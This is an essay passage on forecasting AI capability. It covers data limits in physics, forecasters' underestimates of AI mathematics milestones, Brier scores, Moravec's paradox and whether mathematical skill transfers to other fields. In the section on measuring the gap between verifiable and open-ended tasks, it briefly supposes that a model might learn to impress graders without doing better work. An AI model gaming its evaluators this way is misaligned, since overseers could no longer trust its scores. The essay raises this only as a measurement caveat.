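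Even with the right instrument, collecting data takes time. Suppose that a new particle would add 10 events a year to the 100 that a detector records anyway. After t years there are about 10t extra events, but the ordinary ones vary by chance by about √(100t), so the ratio of signal to noise is

10t / √(100t) = √t

Particle physicists usually require a ratio of 5 before they claim a discovery, which in this case would take 25 years. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a physicist would have to wait just as long. It might shorten the wait by analyzing the data better. If it removed half of the ordinary events without losing any of the new ones, the wait would fall to 12.5 years.

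In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) doubts for similar reasons that AI will soon "solve physics". Like Jacobs, he compares mathematics to chess because of its formal rules, but he says physics starts with experiments. Even Einstein depended on people who had spent years getting equipment to produce usable data. Frank argues that AI can help design an experiment but cannot anticipate what a new one will reveal. He adds that scientists mostly study complex things such as mountains, planets and societies, which nobody can derive from axioms. In his view, scientists have to live in the world to know what these things are and which questions about them matter, and current AI is very bad at this kind of understanding.

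This is a good argument that physics will advance more slowly than mathematics, but it does not show that machines will be worse at physics than people. People cannot predict the result of a new experiment either. A machine can use people's measurements without having experienced the physical world itself. The News International also reports that AI already runs some laboratory experiments.

Physicists have also sometimes predicted things before anyone had seen them. James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied the existence of radio waves more than 20 years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Old data can also contain overlooked clues. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915. A model that could search every published measurement for such anomalies might find others without new experiments.

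A better choice of experiments could save even more time. Suppose that 1,000 theories fit the existing data and that physicists can run one experiment a year, each with a yes-or-no result. Finding the right theory could take 999 years if each experiment rules out only one theory, but at most ten if each rules out half of those that remain.

The shared-limits view therefore fits experimental physics best, although people may still be far from the limit. Machines might choose experiments much better than physicists do and learn more from each one. But no learner can be sure of picking the right theory out of 1,000 with fewer than ten yes-or-no results, and someone still has to build the instruments that produce them.

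## What this means for forecasts of AI capability

To forecast what AI will be able to do, we have to judge where it will get stuck. Mathematics is a good test of this judgment because forecasters had put dates or probabilities on several milestones that AI reached in 2025 and 2026. Most forecasters expected these milestones to take longer, in some cases decades longer.

### Forecasts of olympiad gold

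In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting contests). One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

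A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955 on this question, and the domain experts scored 0.835. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had won gold by then, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005.

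One bad score does not prove that someone forecasts badly, since events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about one time in 43. But the same people also underestimated models on three other tests. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that models achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
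| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the results were not independent. It is fairer to count the superforecasters' forecasts as one large mistake than as four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation assumes independence.

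In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt found that the median date for olympiad gold on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was 2028. That forecast was for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which covers only open-source AI. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind models that reached gold level in July 2025 were closed, so the question stayed unresolved, and a Metaculus page by qumeric (2022) later showed a median of August 2026 for it. Citing 2028 as a forecast for all AI therefore overstates the forecasters' error.

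### Forecasts of famous open problems

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One question was when it would be feasible for an AI system, given a list of long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, to solve one without further human input. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build such a system within a year if it wanted to.

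The survey's chart of expected dates puts this task after the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave machines an even chance of reaching that point by 2047. This order is possible because a machine could beat people at everything they do and still fail at a problem that nobody has solved. But OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof less than three years after the survey. Company staff guided the agents, so the result does not quite meet the condition of no human input, but the forecast still looks about 20 years too late.

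The way researchers ask such questions also has a large effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues got answers that implied 17 years when they asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, but 34 years when they named fixed years and asked for probabilities.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The median answer was about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them below 30% and another quarter above 81%.

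Dan Mayland explained his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He noticed that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

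Because of this rule, the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 cannot count before September 2028. Mayland will get an excellent score for 2027, although AI produced the proof before then. The institute took seven years after publication to decide on the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem that people had solved. A similar delay would postpone recognition of the Navier–Stokes proof until 2033, and forecasters who gave a low probability for 2030 would score well too. Before we use a forecast as evidence about AI, we need to check whether it predicts when a problem will be solved or when the institute will recognize the solution.

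The Metaculus page *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) showed a median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis in late 2025, based on forecasts from only 21 people. Levent Alpöge announced his proof with Claude about a year later.

### Steinhardt's and Hilton's predictions

In 2023, Steinhardt gave a 50% chance that a model in 2030 would beat the median professor at San Diego on random theorems from a combinatorics journal. By October 2026, OpenAI's model had fully solved more than 200 previously unsolved problems. The journal's theorems already have human proofs, so a 2026 model would very probably win this contest, four years before his date. He was right that models would not level off near the limit of human ability, but he expected slower progress.

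After the 2025 olympiad results, Hilton wrote in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that vastly superhuman mathematics was a serious possibility within four to eight years, or between about 2029 and 2033. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for far longer than the ten years of human work in his definition. But the definition also requires reliability, and OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it was given in October. We don't know how many of the others a person could solve in ten years, so we can't tell how close AI is to meeting his definition.

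The record of 2026 shows no sign of the temporary slowdown Hilton thought possible. He deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which may be one reason progress was faster than he expected.

He also forecast that AI would automate no more than a few percent of the economy by 2033. He based this partly on the revenue of AI companies, which he put at about 0.01% of world output. If that revenue grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for its own, and tenfold again in the next four, it would reach 1% in 2033. It is too early to tell whether this forecast is right.

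### Why many forecasts were too slow

Mayland said he had to guard against ranking tasks by how hard people find them, because a problem that seemed extremely hard to him might be fairly easy for a machine with enough computing power. He mentioned Moravec's paradox as a possible source of error in his forecast.

The slow rate at which people had solved the Millennium problems was a reasonable summary of human achievement, but it contained almost no information about machines. By Mayland's rough count, the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average, and people had solved one. That is one solution in 700 problem-years. At this rate, the chance of a solution to any of the six open problems in five years is about 4% (6 × 5 / 700 ≈ 0.04).

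How hard a task is for people cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the tournament's forecasters also underestimated how well models would answer questions about long passages, which educated people do well. General caution about technology doesn't fully explain the errors either, since the same forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had by 2024. Some earlier forecasts of AI had been too fast. Grace and colleagues found that, for 15 of 18 tasks from a 2016 survey, researchers in 2023 expected AI to take longer than respondents had expected in 2016.

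A second reason is that people often start from what current models can do and add whatever improvement feels reasonable. Steinhardt recommended measuring how fast models had been improving and extending the trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a program that did this, though partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

Trends can also mislead, because they reflect only the methods developers used while the trends were being measured. The 2022 forecasters had not seen what reinforcement learning with reliable checks would do for mathematics. In September 2025, Epoch AI extended the trends on existing tests and expected that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs. By August 2026, OpenAI's model was writing Lean proofs of its own new results.

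A scale based on human difficulty can predict AI progress correctly for a while. In a comment on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a LessWrong reader compared problems by how long they take people to solve. School problems counted as 1, olympiad problems as 100, typical research problems as 10,000 and the hardest as 1,000,000. The reader rated GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10, which suggested that GPT-5 would reach olympiad level. That was about right, since OpenAI released GPT-5 within weeks of the company's olympiad result. On the same scale, AI would not reach the hardest problems until GPT-9, but it settled some of them while OpenAI's models were still in the GPT-6 generation.

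### Ranking tasks by Moravec's paradox

If ranking tasks by human difficulty is a poor guide to AI capability, perhaps forecasters should reverse the ranking. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tried this for the whole economy. Like Moravec, he starts from evolution, which he thinks mainly improved the brain's design and learning methods, especially for seeing and moving. To match people at these skills, machines need either equally good methods or much more data.

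Erdil also suggests that large differences in people's skill at a task are a sign that evolution has not improved human ability at it much. Nearly everyone can walk and see well, but the best mathematicians are far better than the median person, even after the same amount of training. People judge a task to be hard when they see such large differences. He therefore expects AI to automate tasks sooner when the best people are much better than the median person.

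By this reasoning, he expected abstract work in mathematics and science, including AI research, to be among the first kinds of work AI could do, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and parts of senior management. He expected car repair, plumbing and surgery to take longer because they require skilled perception and movement. Teaching and pharmacy are usually done in person too, but he did not put them in this later group because they depend less on such skills.

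Erdil made his prediction about mathematics before models could do much research, and it has held up very well. But mathematics also has good feedback, whereas the results of a management decision may take years to appear, so management is a better test of his reasoning. Erdil expected AI to make managers much more productive early on, although he warned that data would be scarce. Hilton expected management to lag.

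The gap in performance between people can also be a misleading guide to how hard a task is for computers. Some investors earn far more than others, but luck and private information explain part of that, and stock prices are still hard for computers to predict. Erdil treats the gap as one clue among several. He also thinks that how hard a task is for humans is related to how hard it is for machines, because he believes brains and artificial networks work in fundamentally similar ways.

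### Whether strength in mathematics carries over

Much of the interest in mathematical AI comes from the hope, or fear, that an AI good at mathematics will be good at other things too. This is natural, since people who are very good at mathematics can usually learn many other things. The LessWrong user who made the $500 bet thought that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would have no other fundamental advantage. He argued that language models already had common sense, so a model that also learned to reason and search well should be good at tasks such as designing a game.

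Another reader replied that skills which seem to require general intelligence in people are often separable in machines. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, became superhuman at the board game Go without learning to do anything else. Language models are much broader, but the example shows why we cannot assume that abilities found together in people will also occur together in machines. That assumption is closely related to ranking tasks by human difficulty.

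The best argument for transfer from mathematics to other fields is that learning to find mistakes in prose proofs teaches a model to follow a long argument. That should also help with software, as one of Hilton's readers expected. The physics results fit this, since models now do very well on many derivations that Lean cannot check.

Hilton accepts that some transfer of skills is likely and thinks it may already be happening. But he expects it to weaken as models move into specialized research, where progress depends on finely tuned intuitions about particular objects. An expert in algebraic geometry does not become a good shop manager by proving more theorems, and Hilton thinks machine learning models usually transfer skills less well than people do. Similarly, in the experiment with made-up functions, the skill carried over only to a task whose basic operations the model already knew.

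Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the time people and organizations need to change will largely determine how soon AI affects society. If they are right, a forecaster who sees AI prove a famous theorem should raise the estimate for software a good deal, and the estimate for running a school much less.

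Such a gap is hard to measure, because tasks without a verifier also lack a reliable score. Graders might miss progress in open-ended work, or a model might learn to impress them without doing better work. A good experiment would be to train two copies of a model with the same computing power, give only one of them extra practice in mathematics, and compare them on tasks such as planning and negotiation. Experts would have to judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. Until there is more evidence of this kind, we should expect training in mathematics to improve performance on similar tasks, and be much less confident that it helps with very different ones.

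### When AI speeds up AI research

Progress in mathematics and coding could also help other fields indirectly. Even if skill in proofs did not transfer, AI that is good at code could help researchers build a better model, which might then be better at everything. One of Hilton's readers guessed that automating all research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast. But faster research would not shorten the wait for data that only the outside world can provide, such as how a manager's decisions turn out after five years.

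The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts a lot of weight on this effect. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

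On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project made a much bigger change to its forecasts. All the forecasters behind that update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

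The main evidence offered for these forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is relevant but limited evidence. AI research has better feedback than most fields because a training run produces measurable results. The forecast that AI will replace AI researchers is therefore easier to defend than the forecast that it will beat experts at virtually all tasks, which depends on feedback and data in every other field.

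Pretraining loss is another measure of progress, and it does not depend on how hard people find a task. By METR's figures, the probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct token of the company's code rose by an average of about 2% a year until early 2026. Since the sevenfold acceleration in February, it has risen by about 17% a year. The acceleration is surprising because the usual formulas for how loss falls with more computing power suggest that progress should slow down.

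The trend is good evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but a poor basis for predicting when models will be able to do a particular task. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model far better at proofs without making it better at predicting text, and a company could lower the loss on a sample of code by training on more code like it.

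### A procedure for forecasting a task

Instead of placing a task on a single scale of difficulty, we can ask four questions about it:

1. What holds people back?
2. Does it also hold back a model that can write out its steps and use tools?
3. What feedback can the model get, and how fast and reliable is it?
4. What new data or experiments does the task require?

The answers differ greatly between three tasks that are all very hard for people.

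| | Proving a stated conjecture | Finding a new physical theory | Running a clinical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds people back | Memory, time and knowledge of too few fields | Lack of the right idea or the right measurements | Enrolling patients and waiting for results |
| Does it hold back a model? | Much less | Missing measurements do; ideas might | Yes |
| Feedback | Lean can check a formal proof | Many theories may fit the existing data | One main result after several years |
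| New data | None | Often a new experiment | Hundreds or thousands of patients |

To forecast whether a model will solve a conjecture, we should start from how often recent models have solved similar problems. The 6% success rate from OpenAI's October release is a reasonable first estimate for a similar problem that no strong model has tried. The estimate should be lower if several strong models have already failed, and higher for later models. How long people have failed to solve the problem should affect the estimate less.

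For a physical theory, we need separate forecasts for the idea and the test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will propose a correct new theory by 2030, and a 20% chance that an experiment able to confirm it will have produced results by 2040. The chance of a confirmed theory by this route is 10%. A more capable model could raise the first probability a lot, but the second depends mostly on money and construction. The exception is a theory that explains an anomaly in old data, as general relativity did with Mercury's orbit, because some of the evidence already exists.

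Suppose a drug lowers the share of patients who have a heart attack within two years from 10% to 8%. A clinical trial needs about 3,200 patients on the drug and 3,200 not on it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. If hospitals enroll 200 patients a month, enrollment takes 32 months, and doctors have to follow the last patient for another 24. With a year for planning and analysis, the trial takes 68 months. An AI that did the planning and analysis instantly would save only 12 months.

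AI could save much more time by finding a better drug. If the drug lowered the share of patients who have heart attacks to 5%, about 430 patients in each group would be enough. Enrollment would take a little over four months, and the whole trial would take about 28 months, plus planning and analysis. A forecast of medical progress should therefore depend mainly on how good AI becomes at choosing drugs and how fast hospitals can test them, and a proof of another famous conjecture would be little evidence about either.
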